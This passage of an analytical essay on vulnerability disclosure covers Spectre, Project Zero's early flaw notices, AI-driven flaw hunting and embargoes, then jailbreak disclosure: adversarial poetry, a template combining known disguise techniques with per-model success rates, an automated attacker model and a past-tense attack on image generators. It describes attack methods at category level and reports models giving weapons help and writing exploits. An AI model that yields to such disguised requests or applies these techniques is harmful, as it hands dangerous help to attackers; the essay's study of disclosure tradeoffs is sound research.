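Naming the class helped defenders by giving academics a research field with conferences, funding and a shared vocabulary. Academics have generally reported their findings to vendors first, and they also build defences. *dfence* (2026) proposes hardware and software barriers that stop speculation only where it could leak secrets. *Janus* (2026) uses the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, to add protection on Arm processors.

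It is much harder to tell how much of this came from the name. Horn published detailed explanations of all three variants and released the demonstration code, and Kocher and colleagues printed an example of vulnerable code in their paper, so researchers had almost everything they needed in the first week. Spectre is evidence about what happens when a class is fully disclosed after a long embargo, and much weaker evidence about announcing a class while withholding the methods.

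Spectre provided one small test of withholding technical details. In early May 2018 the German magazine c't reported that researchers had found eight more Spectre flaws in Intel processors and rated four of them high risk, without publishing the technical details. Speculative Store Bypass became public about two and a half weeks later, according to WeLiveSecurity's timeline (2018). No attack is known to have resulted in that time. But the vendors were already working on fixes and users had nothing to install, so the report probably did little for defenders either.

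Defenders probably need details more for a class of attack than for a flaw in a single product. Intel can fix an Intel flaw after a private report. The people who could act on Spectre included browser developers, compiler writers and designers of chips that didn't exist yet, and nobody could have briefed all of them in private. Many of them needed to understand the mechanism before they could help. This is a good reason to publish the full details of a class eventually, but not before the first fixes are available. Manion warned the Senate that telling the public about a problem without providing a defence gives adversaries an advantage.

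The race model can be used to estimate roughly how an early announcement would have changed the time attackers had the method before a fix. Suppose Google had announced in June 2017 that speculative execution leaked secrets, without explaining how, and that attackers then took an average of one week to find Meltdown, as the Amsterdam student did. If the announcement had halved the 31 weeks that the fixes took, attackers could have expected to have the method for about 14.5 weeks before the fix. Without an announcement, the figure is 7.9 weeks, using the basic example's λ of 0.02 a week. The announcement would have reduced attackers' expected time only if it had led to fixes within nine weeks, and Intel's first updates made computers crash even though it had seven months to prepare them.

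## Is it still safe to announce only that a flaw exists, now that AI can search for it?

Google Project Zero told only the chip makers about Spectre in 2017, but since July 2025 it has publicly announced each flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it to the vendor, often weeks or months before there is a fix. This trial, called Reporting Transparency, began just as AI models were becoming able to search software for flaws with little human help. An attacker with such a model might need much less of a hint than the researcher who rediscovered the DNS flaw in 51 hours.

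### Notices that name only the product

Each notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the vendor's 90 days run out. One of the first six, listed on July 29 in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), concerned the Dolby Unified Decoder. Dolby received the report on June 27 and had until September 25 to fix the flaw. The notice didn't give the flaw's severity, the kind of mistake behind it or any way to exploit it. Dolby fixed the flaw on September 18.

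Tim Willis of Google Project Zero said the notices are mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A chip maker may have a fix ready before the phone makers that use its chips have added it to their updates. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hopes that phone makers that see a notice will ask their supplier about it. Project Zero usually declines requests for the full report because sharing reports under embargo has led to leaks and slower patches.

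Willis repeats Project Zero's view that merely knowing a flaw exists doesn't help attackers, and calls a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that a notice with no severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors, though a commenter replied that half of the first notices concerned Google's own products.

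By contrast, the Zero Day Initiative, which acquires flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, doesn't name the affected product before publication. Its *Upcoming Advisories* lists 719 unpublished flaws by vendor and severity. This deals with Schneier's worry about panic and gives attackers less idea where to look, but it doesn't help a phone maker work out which component to ask about.

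Google still described the scheme as a trial in November 2026, and its lists don't show vendors fixing flaws faster. Between February 2015 and the start of the trial, vendors fixed about 85% of Project Zero's reported flaws within 90 days. The share is about two-thirds for the flaws in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025), and 80% (37 of 46) for those that its *Reporting Transparency* (2026) dates between January and early August 2026. The comparison is rough because the team now focuses on chips, drivers and media software, which may take longer to fix. But Google's own products were among the slowest to be fixed. Three flaws in its BigWave component took about 200 days, and five of the six overdue flaws on the 2026 list are in Android or Pixel phones.

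The lists have even less information about the upstream patch gap, and they don't track attacks. Their column for the first user device known to have received the fix is marked "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 resolved entries in 2026.

Attackers probably learn very little from a single notice, but they can learn more from a group of them. On August 25, 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image codecs, the software that decodes pictures. Anyone reading the list could infer that someone had found a productive way to search that code, and could use an AI model to search the same code.

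### Thousands of flaws announced at once

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore described only a few in detail, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It described others in general terms, including one in an unnamed program that cloud providers use to keep customers' systems apart on a shared machine.

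Anthropic also withheld the model, giving it only to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their software first. But it did reveal that this kind of search works. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning. In Bostrom's terms, the knowledge that such a search works is an idea hazard, and it applied to all software at once.

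To show that the undisclosed flaws existed, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments on April 7. It ran each report or exploit through SHA-3, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a code, and published the code, which has 56 characters at the setting Anthropic used. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly recover a file from its code or construct two different files with the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then run the file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the published code. A match shows that Anthropic had that exact file on April 7.

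The secrecy depends on the file being hard to guess. If the file contained only the name of the affected program, an attacker could run every likely name through SHA-3 and look for a match. A long technical report is safe from this, and a finder can protect a short one by adding random characters.

However, a commitment proves nothing about what is in the file until the finder publishes it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files "could be empty". Until then, Kaminsky's worry that a dishonest company could invent a flaw still applies. A company that never published the file would, though, leave a public record of its broken promise. Commitments also can't show that a flaw is severe or that the vendor has received the report.

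In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The tests available now contradict him, at least on exploits. In a US government evaluation of exploit writing, Mythos scored 57.2, and the best public model from another US developer scored 40.7.

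Later evidence better supports the complaint about patches. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security vendor VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the figures, and notes that the record covers only what Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products.

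### What happened at the firms that had Mythos

The restricted release also created a natural experiment, which Thomas Mosk analysed in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). Thirteen large US organisations had early access, twelve from the launch and IBM from May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from all its models since September 2025. Mosk compared how monthly flaw disclosures changed in the two groups between the six months before April 2026 and the six months after. This method controls for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all of them in a particular month.

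| Outcome at firms with Mythos | Estimated change | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws disclosed | Up 120%, or about 36 more per firm each month | Chinese firms |
| Flaws disclosed, to May 2026 only | Up 40%, less certain | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up 150% | Chinese firms |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
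| Number of flaws exploited within three months | No clear change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |

The groups differ in more than their access to Mythos. Chinese firms are smaller, operate under different disclosure rules and could use Chinese AI models. The comparison with non-Chinese firms, which gives a smaller estimate, may be fairer, but it has to end in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June. A placebo test with the launch date set a year earlier found no effect, as it should.

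The exploited share fell mainly because firms disclosed many more flaws while attackers used about as many as before. Mosk can rule out a doubling of the number exploited, but not a moderate rise or fall. The amount of public exploit code, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to disclosures. People could evidently write exploits for the additional flaws, but attackers mostly didn't use them, at least in the first three months.

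This is good news for defenders, but it is weak evidence on whether it's safe to announce a flaw before a fix exists, because firms usually publish a flaw together with a patch and the attackers in this period didn't have Mythos. Vendors also took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The data make a slowdown of more than 13% unlikely, but they cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so they leave out the backlog.

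### How much a hint is worth to an AI model

AI raises λ, the rate at which attackers find a flaw without help. It can also raise the hint multiplier h, depending on what the hint contains. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD by running Mythos about a thousand times, usually focusing each run on a different file, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. An attacker who knows only the product has to pay for the whole search, while one who knows the right file might pay for a single run, about 1/400 of the cost. That saving is probably near the upper limit, since a single run can miss the flaw and the other runs found several dozen more flaws.

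A precise hint also makes up for a weaker model. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) cites a test by the AI security company Aisle, which isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected the most prominent flaw. This suggests that an announcement naming the faulty component could help attackers without access to a model like Mythos. The test doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaw in the whole program, because Aisle had already done the hardest part by picking out the code.

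In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy posted a fix for cohttp, a library for web servers written in the OCaml programming language. The flaw could let outsiders read a server's private files. Willison (2026) reported that within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw, apparently because automated tools were monitoring public code. Madhavapeddy then tried to reproduce the attack with AI. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote an exploit from a vague description in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

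Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed the conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" now seems to be enough for attackers. That goes a bit further than the evidence, because the first probes followed a public code change, which reveals far more than a rumour. The DeepSeek test comes closer to testing a rumour, but it was one attempt on one small library, and the person who wrote the description already knew the answer. A notice about a small, obscure library would help attackers much more than a notice about Windows with no further detail, which would leave a model with tens of millions of lines of code to search.

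### The Dirty Frag embargo

Dirty Frag is a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim found it around the beginning of May 2026, after noticing that the fixes for an earlier flaw, Copy Fail, were insufficient. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) described the case in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*. Kim followed the usual Linux procedure of explaining the danger to a closed list of security engineers and putting the fix in the public code without drawing attention to it. Only the fact that the change mattered for security was under embargo.

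Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws involved nine hours after Kim did. RAND put the rate of rediscovery before AI at 5.7% a year. One quick rediscovery doesn't establish a new rate, especially since Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that part of Linux, but it shows that reporting a flaw privately may offer little protection.

A different person ended the embargo. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, posted a link to the code change without comment. He often does this with Linux changes, and his followers take it to mean the change fixes a security flaw. A researcher called _SiCk followed the link, identified the flaw and published a working exploit on May 7, five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho reports that _SiCk had no inside information. Kim then published the details too, before complete patches were available, according to Open Source For You's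 *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*.

The bare link was a very efficient partial disclosure because it showed an expert which of many public changes to examine, without describing the flaw. AI could point everyone to such changes without their having to wait for Spengler.

Kaufman gave the code change to three models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. Given the full entry from the public code history, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all immediately identified it as one. Given only the changed lines, Gemini's answer was a confident yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no. Kaufman ran each test once, without a control group, and warned readers not to rely on the comparison between models.

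The missing control group matters because most code changes have nothing to do with security. If one change in 50 fixes a security flaw, and a model catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest, only about 16% of the changes it flags would be real security fixes. But an attacker would still have to study only about six flagged changes to find a real fix, instead of 50 changes without the model. Kaufman adds that AI is finding so many flaws that security fixes make up a growing share of all changes, which improves attackers' odds.

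He concludes that the traditions of fixing flaws quietly and embargoing them for 90 days are both failing, because quiet fixes rely on nobody noticing and embargoes rely on nobody else finding the flaw. Long embargoes can increase risk by making the flaw seem less urgent and limiting who can work on it. He tentatively favours very short embargoes that become shorter over time, which he thinks are practical because AI speeds up defenders as well.

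### Should a flaw found with AI count as already public?

Open-source developers had begun arguing about this on the public mailing list oss-security shortly before Dirty Frag. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, software for running cloud services, was receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with AI, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on researchers' prompts, and that the models could then reveal those flaws to other users.

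Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that developers should treat such flaws as public. His best evidence came from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat and had seen several independent groups using AI report the same flaw while it was under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that if two honest researchers can find a flaw, so can a criminal, who won't report it. Embargoes also take effort to run, which can delay the patch. Tarreau (2026), a developer who had predicted months earlier that embargoes would end, had already started releasing fixes immediately with the revealing details removed. He thought that a determined attacker could get the same results by running a small model several times.

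Tarreau's method has a drawback for defenders. In an exchange that Obenour (2026) continued, Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, replied that the people who pass fixes on to users miss some security fixes when developers hide their purpose. As AI gets better at recognising such fixes, hiding their purpose may mislead busy defenders more than attackers.

On the other side, Stanley collected arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. Some business contracts forbid AI companies from training on customers' prompts. Even without such a contract, new data took about six months to get into a model, twice as long as OpenStack's maximum embargo. And searching with AI is slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw this way just means that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

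The third argument is the strongest, and the OpenBSD search supports it. An attacker who starts today may spend thousands of dollars and find several dozen flaws, none of them the one under embargo. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* measured how far two searches of the same code overlap by comparing Google's AI system Big Sleep with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments put the potential overlap at roughly 60%. Two AI systems might overlap more than an AI system and a fuzzer. Both figures are higher than Herr and colleagues' estimates from before AI, but a second searcher would still miss many flaws, so treating every AI-found flaw as public goes too far.

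A company calling itself ROI AI, which reports flaws, also objected. It said that it had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports and that nobody had told it any were duplicates. ROI AI (2026) argued that private reports let developers work at their own pace, while public ones enable attackers. When OpenStack made one of its serious reports public, ROI AI said it would never have sent the report if it had known that would happen. Bachmeyer suspected that ROI AI's messages were AI-generated marketing, and noted that overwhelmed developers may not reply to duplicates. But if other finders feel the same way as ROI AI, a project that publishes every report immediately may receive fewer of them.

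Coopersmith (2026) noted that Linux developers and the maintainers of three major DNS programs seemed to be moving towards Stanley's original view. Stanley himself settled on a compromise of using embargoes only when necessary and being careful about giving embargoed information to public AI services.

### Quick fixes and slow ones

AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them. Walton (2026) pointed out that models can sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, though only a project with thorough tests can safely rely on them. Some projects already fix flaws quickly. On Project Zero's 2026 list, the developers of FreeType, which draws text on screens, fixed four flaws in four days or less, and Linux developers took between 7 and 31 days, but several Samsung flaws took more than 70 days to fix. Faster coding wouldn't have prevented the four-week delay with the PHP flaws that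 led site owners to take their websites offline in October. The finders sent their report on August 24, and the PHP team didn't acknowledge it until September 21, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced.

How long a fix takes matters a lot in the race model. The table uses illustrative values: attackers search ten times as fast as in the basic example (λ = 0.2 a week), an announcement contains a good hint for an AI model (h = 10), and the announcement halves the time to the fix (s = 2).

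| Time to the fix under silence | Chance attackers find the method first, silence | Same, announcement | Expected exposed time, silence | Same, announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 weeks | 99% | Over 99.9% | 21.0 weeks | 12.5 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 70% | 99.8% | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 33% | 86% | 2.5 days | 4.0 days |

If the fix would take six months, announcing the flaw reduces the time attackers have to use it, even though the announcement gives them such a good hint. If the fix would take two weeks, defenders who stay silent have a good chance of finishing before attackers find the flaw, and an announcement removes most of that chance. Announcing and staying silent leave the flaw exposed for the same amount of time when the fix takes about six weeks. Faster AI search therefore strengthens the case against long silence and for silence during a short embargo.

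A notice that names only a popular product probably has an h much closer to 1. If h were 1.2, the notice would need to shorten the wait by only about 9% to break even on exposed time. Project Zero's lists don't show a gain that large so far, but without a comparison group, no one could reliably detect such a small gain from them.

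## What have jailbreak researchers kept back, and what did their announcements give away?

Anyone with a chat window can test a hint about a jailbreak, so the amount an announcement reveals matters more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Researchers have disclosed very different amounts, from only the claim that a jailbreak exists to working code.

### A bare claim

On July 24, 2026, Pliny the Liberator, who had jailbroken OpenAI's open-weight models the year before, said a new jailbreak worked on all the flagship AI models but did not publish it. Because Pliny had published earlier jailbreaks, readers could easily conclude from the decision to withhold this one that it was unusually powerful. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

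Attackers could learn little from the news that some jailbreak existed. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about a red team (a group that attacks systems to test them), reported that the team had succeeded against every leading model it tried. The word "all" in Pliny's claim was more informative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, those from Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but none in the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone else did find a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Still, an attacker who had decided that Claude and ChatGPT weren't worth the effort would have reason to reconsider after reading Pliny's claim.

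Vendors may be able to learn more from a bare claim than attackers can. Kaminsky could test his DNS attack on his own machines, but anyone testing a jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it to the vendor's servers. A vendor that logs its traffic might find the prompt there, especially if it knows roughly when the tests took place or which account the jailbreaker uses. This wouldn't work for traffic that the vendor has agreed not to store, or for open-weight models that people run themselves. Where it does work, the claim could speed up the fix without helping attackers as much.

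A vendor won't spend staff time on such a search unless it believes the claim. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had disputed Pliny's June claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The same doubt applied to the July claim, because without the prompt outsiders couldn't check whether the models still refused the most dangerous requests.

### Adversarial poetry

In November 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy announced that rewriting a forbidden request as a poem often gets an AI model to answer it. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this on 25 models from nine developers. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six were about cyberattacks, and the rest were about manipulation and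 loss of control over AI. These poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The team then had an AI model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, and those succeeded about 43% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the danger. Three AI models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. An answer counted as unsafe even if it only went along with a harmful request, so some of the successes may have been of little use to a criminal. It is also unclear how much the verse helped, because the paper's abstract reports success rates up to 18 times those of the same requests in prose, while its introduction reports up to three times.

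DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that the researchers withheld their 20 jailbreak poems for security reasons. Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* reports that Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told The Verge that the poems were too dangerous to release, but also that they were something "almost everybody can do". If almost everybody can write such poems, it isn't obvious what withholding these 20 achieves.

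The paper's title gave away the technique. Bisconti and colleagues also described how they built the poems, printed a harmless sample about baking a cake, and outlined the automatic conversion. Prandi revealed a little more in interviews by talking about why some poems worked better than others.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 1.6 attempts on average with the hand-written poems, which had a 62% success rate, and 2.3 with the automated ones, which had a 43% success rate. By this rough estimate, withholding the hand-written poems would add less than one attempt on average.

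This makes the attack look somewhat too easy. The AI model that wrote the verse had five of the hand-written poems as examples of style, which outsiders don't have. Attempts also aren't really independent, since some models resisted much better than others. None of the hand-written poems worked on OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, according to Landymore. The two sets of requests also differed, so poetic skill doesn't explain the whole gap between 62% and 43%. But even if an outsider's poems worked only 20% of the time, success would take five attempts on average, at a few minutes each.

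Withholding the poems kept tested, ready-made requests about weapons from people who wanted a prompt to copy. This helped because a working prompt can spread on social media to people who would never read the paper. Withholding the poems did much less to stop anyone willing to write one or have a chatbot write it.

Withholding the poems probably hindered defenders little too. A vendor that knows about the category can generate thousands of poems and train its model or classifier on them. So both the hint multiplier h and the speed-up s were probably close to what they would have been under full disclosure. The important decision was whether to publish the category. The team could have announced only that "a change of writing style" got past safeguards. That would have left attackers more to work out, but other researchers could have done very little with such a paper.

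Federico Pierucci, another member of the team, told DW that fairy tales might work as well, and that a request can in principle be rewritten in countless ways that don't trigger a model's safeguards. A vendor that trains its model to resist only poems would leave it vulnerable to those other forms, and Pierucci's remarks gave attackers an idea of what to try next.

### Known techniques in an undisclosed combination

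In August 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper was at MATS, an AI safety research programme, working on monitors that detect when an AI agent is misbehaving. To give the monitors examples to learn from, Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt that got AI models to produce realistic transcripts of agents behaving badly. On September 9 Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether a criminal could adapt the prompt. Two or three hours of changes turned it into a template that could get a model to answer almost any harmful question placed inside it. About three days later, Barton-Cooper had confirmed that the template worked on three of the four leading models of the time.

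Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the original prompt with the rest of the project's code. Anyone who then had the same idea could have built a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, and vendors would have had no warning.

The jailbreak combines several well-known ways of disguising a harmful request as a legitimate task. In a public description in 2026, Barton-Cooper named the general techniques and cited the papers that introduced them, but left out the prompt and how the techniques fitted together. Barton-Cooper also reported an experiment that removed each of six components in turn, identifying them only by number. Removing the most important one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, while removing another made almost no difference to any model. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can apply for the full version.

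The main test put 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks to 23 models from seven developers. An AI judge scored the answers, and Barton-Cooper counted as successes only those with a perfect score for specific and convincing help, a much stricter standard than Icaro Lab's. On the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. A biologist who reviewed some of Gemini's and Grok's answers found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but also found extensive usable detail on high-risk subjects.

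Results for some of the models appear below. A model with reasoning switched on works through a request in writing before it answers.

| Model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
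| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | Under 1% |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | Under 1% | 0% |

Barton-Cooper started reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025, through official channels where they existed and personal contacts where they didn't. Some developers fixed the weakness, and others went on releasing new models that still had it. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weakness, and it answered 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests with reasoning off, but the later Gemini 3.5 Flash was considerably more resistant. The jailbreak never worked on the newer Claude models. Barton-Cooper thinks better training and classifiers together probably explain this, so it may have had nothing to do with the report.

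xAI's response is the hardest to interpret. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the company sent only an automated reply. Yet Grok 4, which had been among the easiest models to break that autumn, answered only 11% of the requests in later tests. Its visible reasoning often mentioned a new flag for biological risk just before it refused. The company may have acted on the report without replying, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. Either way, a researcher who assumes that a silent vendor is doing nothing, and so publishes everything, could do so while the vendor is preparing a fix.

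Barton-Cooper gave several reasons for publishing a limited account: it contained no new technique, the results could help developers and alert the public, the prompt would stay private, and the developers who could be reached had already been warned. But Barton-Cooper was unsure how much detail was safe, since even a list of the most vulnerable models might direct attackers to the easiest targets. Barton-Cooper also thought that leaving this judgement to an independent researcher was a sign of a broken reporting system.

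Knowing which published techniques to combine can save an attacker a lot of searching, which weakens the argument that the techniques were already public. Suppose a jailbreak needs four of 20 published techniques, which gives 4,845 possible combinations. If only one combination worked, an attacker trying them in random order would need 2,423 attempts on average, and an announcement that named the four techniques would leave only the wording to work out. But if 100 combinations worked, the attacker would need only about 48 attempts on average without any hint.

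These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth for the weaker models, because researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. Naming the techniques probably gave attackers little help in breaking those models. It could have helped them much more with a model that resists nearly every combination, but Barton-Cooper's template didn't work on the newer Claude models. Publishing the list was therefore reasonable for this jailbreak, but would be harder to defend for one that got through the strongest safeguards.

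### One paper that withheld its prompts and one that released them

Two papers from 2026 both observed that the general techniques they used were already public, but they reached opposite decisions about what to publish.

For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an AI model to attack other models. The attacker tried to get five kinds of forbidden help from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation for each model and goal. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three of them with its first message. That is too few conversations to tell which model is safer. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. The paper also leaves out the descriptions of two of the five goals.

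Owiredu-Ashley told no vendor before publication, reasoning that there was no new flaw to report. That fits badly with the decision to withhold the prompts. If the exact wording is useful enough to attackers to be withheld, it would probably also be useful to vendors, who could train their models to refuse it. Researchers can ask Owiredu-Ashley for the full material, but sending the three vendors a private copy would have taken almost no effort.

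The paper also released its attacking model, which makes withholding the prompts even less effective. The experiment produced four jailbreaks in 65 minutes on four powerful graphics processors, so somebody with the attacking model and similar rented hardware could hope to replace the withheld prompts in about an hour. As with the poems, withholding the prompts would still stop someone who just wanted one to paste, but not a moderately skilled attacker.

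In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) released everything. Earlier research had found that chatbots are more likely to comply with a harmful request if it is phrased as a question about the past. Mukhopadhyay automated this attack as PAST2HARM and used it on three image generators. It succeeded 83% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on SD-XL, an open-weight model. The results included explicit sexual images, fabricated newspaper stories about US presidents and Holocaust denial.

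Mukhopadhyay published the code, the jailbreak material and a collection of harmful requests with the images those requests produced. The paper gives sensible defensive uses for this collection, such as testing models before release and training them to refuse similar requests.

But the release gave attackers much more than the public category had. In one of Mukhopadhyay's comparisons, a single rewording succeeded 34% of the time on average, while the automated attack, which keeps adjusting the request, succeeded 62% of the time. Anyone who downloads the code gets the higher rate without having to understand the technique, whereas someone who had read only the earlier research would have started with something like the lower one.

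The examples would have been just as useful to Google and OpenAI if sent privately. A public release makes more sense for defenders nobody can list in advance, such as academics and small companies that build image generators. Because fake newspaper pages do their damage gradually, a tool that speeds up fixes might also reduce total harm, even if it helps attackers at first. No fix will reach the copies of SD-XL that people have already downloaded, but anyone who wanted harmful images from that model could probably already get them easily.

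Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts from both vendors and attackers, while Mukhopadhyay made the code available to both. Software security researchers usually give vendors the details and the public a summary. Barton-Cooper tried to do this, but it took much more work, and at least one reply was automated.

### When the category is the method

Outsiders who knew the category of Kaminsky's DNS attack still needed one precise trick, and couldn't easily tell whether a guess was right.

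Adversarial poetry is different in both respects. A poem doesn't have to be exact or even good. Pierucci told DW that the researchers had no specialist writer and may have been "terrible poets", yet their poems worked more often than not. The attacker also knows immediately whether an attempt worked, because the model either answers or refuses. The same is true of rephrasing a request in the past tense. When many rough versions of an attack succeed and feedback is instant, an attacker usually needs only the name of the category.

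A jailbreak that combines several techniques falls between poetry and the DNS attack in how much its announcement gives away. An attacker can learn what to try from the names of the techniques, but Barton-Cooper experimented with the six components and found that their importance varied from one model to another. An attacker might therefore have to adjust the mixture for each target. This takes some patience or a program that does the adjusting, and Owiredu-Ashley and Mukhopadhyay have both shown that a single researcher can build such a program.

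Someone who finds a jailbreak like the poems should therefore treat naming the category as full disclosure, even if every working example stays private. In the race model, naming it puts h about as high as it can get. Whether the announcement helps depends on how soon vendors can respond, so the finder should warn them before making the category public. Withholding the examples is still worthwhile because it keeps them from people who would only copy and paste, but it gives vendors hardly any extra time.

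### How long a withheld jailbreak stays secret

In May 2022 the company Preamble privately told OpenAI about an attack in which text a model reads overrides its developer's instructions. That September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples of the same weakness on Twitter. The software developer Simon Willison then named it prompt injection.

The secret had lasted about four months, and OpenAI still had no general fix. Companies that built products on its GPT-3 model that summer had no public warning. A warning wouldn't have given them a way to stop the attack, but it might have persuaded some of them not to let a model handle both untrusted text and private data. Design decisions like that were the most useful defence against this class of attack, and companies had to know about the problem to make them.

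Something similar happened to Barton-Cooper when Pliny independently developed and published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 that used a comparable disguise. OpenAI released that model in December 2025, so Pliny's jailbreak appeared at least three months after Barton-Cooper's discovery. Barton-Cooper took the independent rediscovery as evidence of a natural weakness in the models, which developers should investigate and fix. By the time Barton-Cooper published the redacted account, one of the main ideas behind the prompt had been public for months.

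Treating these as two rediscoveries in about 32 weeks gives a rate of roughly 0.06 a week, about the same as for Spectre. At that rate, somebody else would have an 80% chance of finding a given jailbreak within 26 weeks. This estimate is probably too high, since we know of both cases partly because somebody rediscovered the attack, and jailbreaks that nobody else found are left out. The calculation also leaves out people who found a jailbreak and kept quiet, and counting them would raise the rate. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a finder should expect to keep a natural-seeming jailbreak secret for months at most.

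An attacker doesn't need the same jailbreak, however, because any jailbreak that gets an answer will do. Davies reported that the red team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other categories of harm. The red team were experts, and some vendors have since strengthened their safeguards. But if a skilled team can break a model in ten minutes, keeping one prompt secret does almost nothing to stop skilled attackers.

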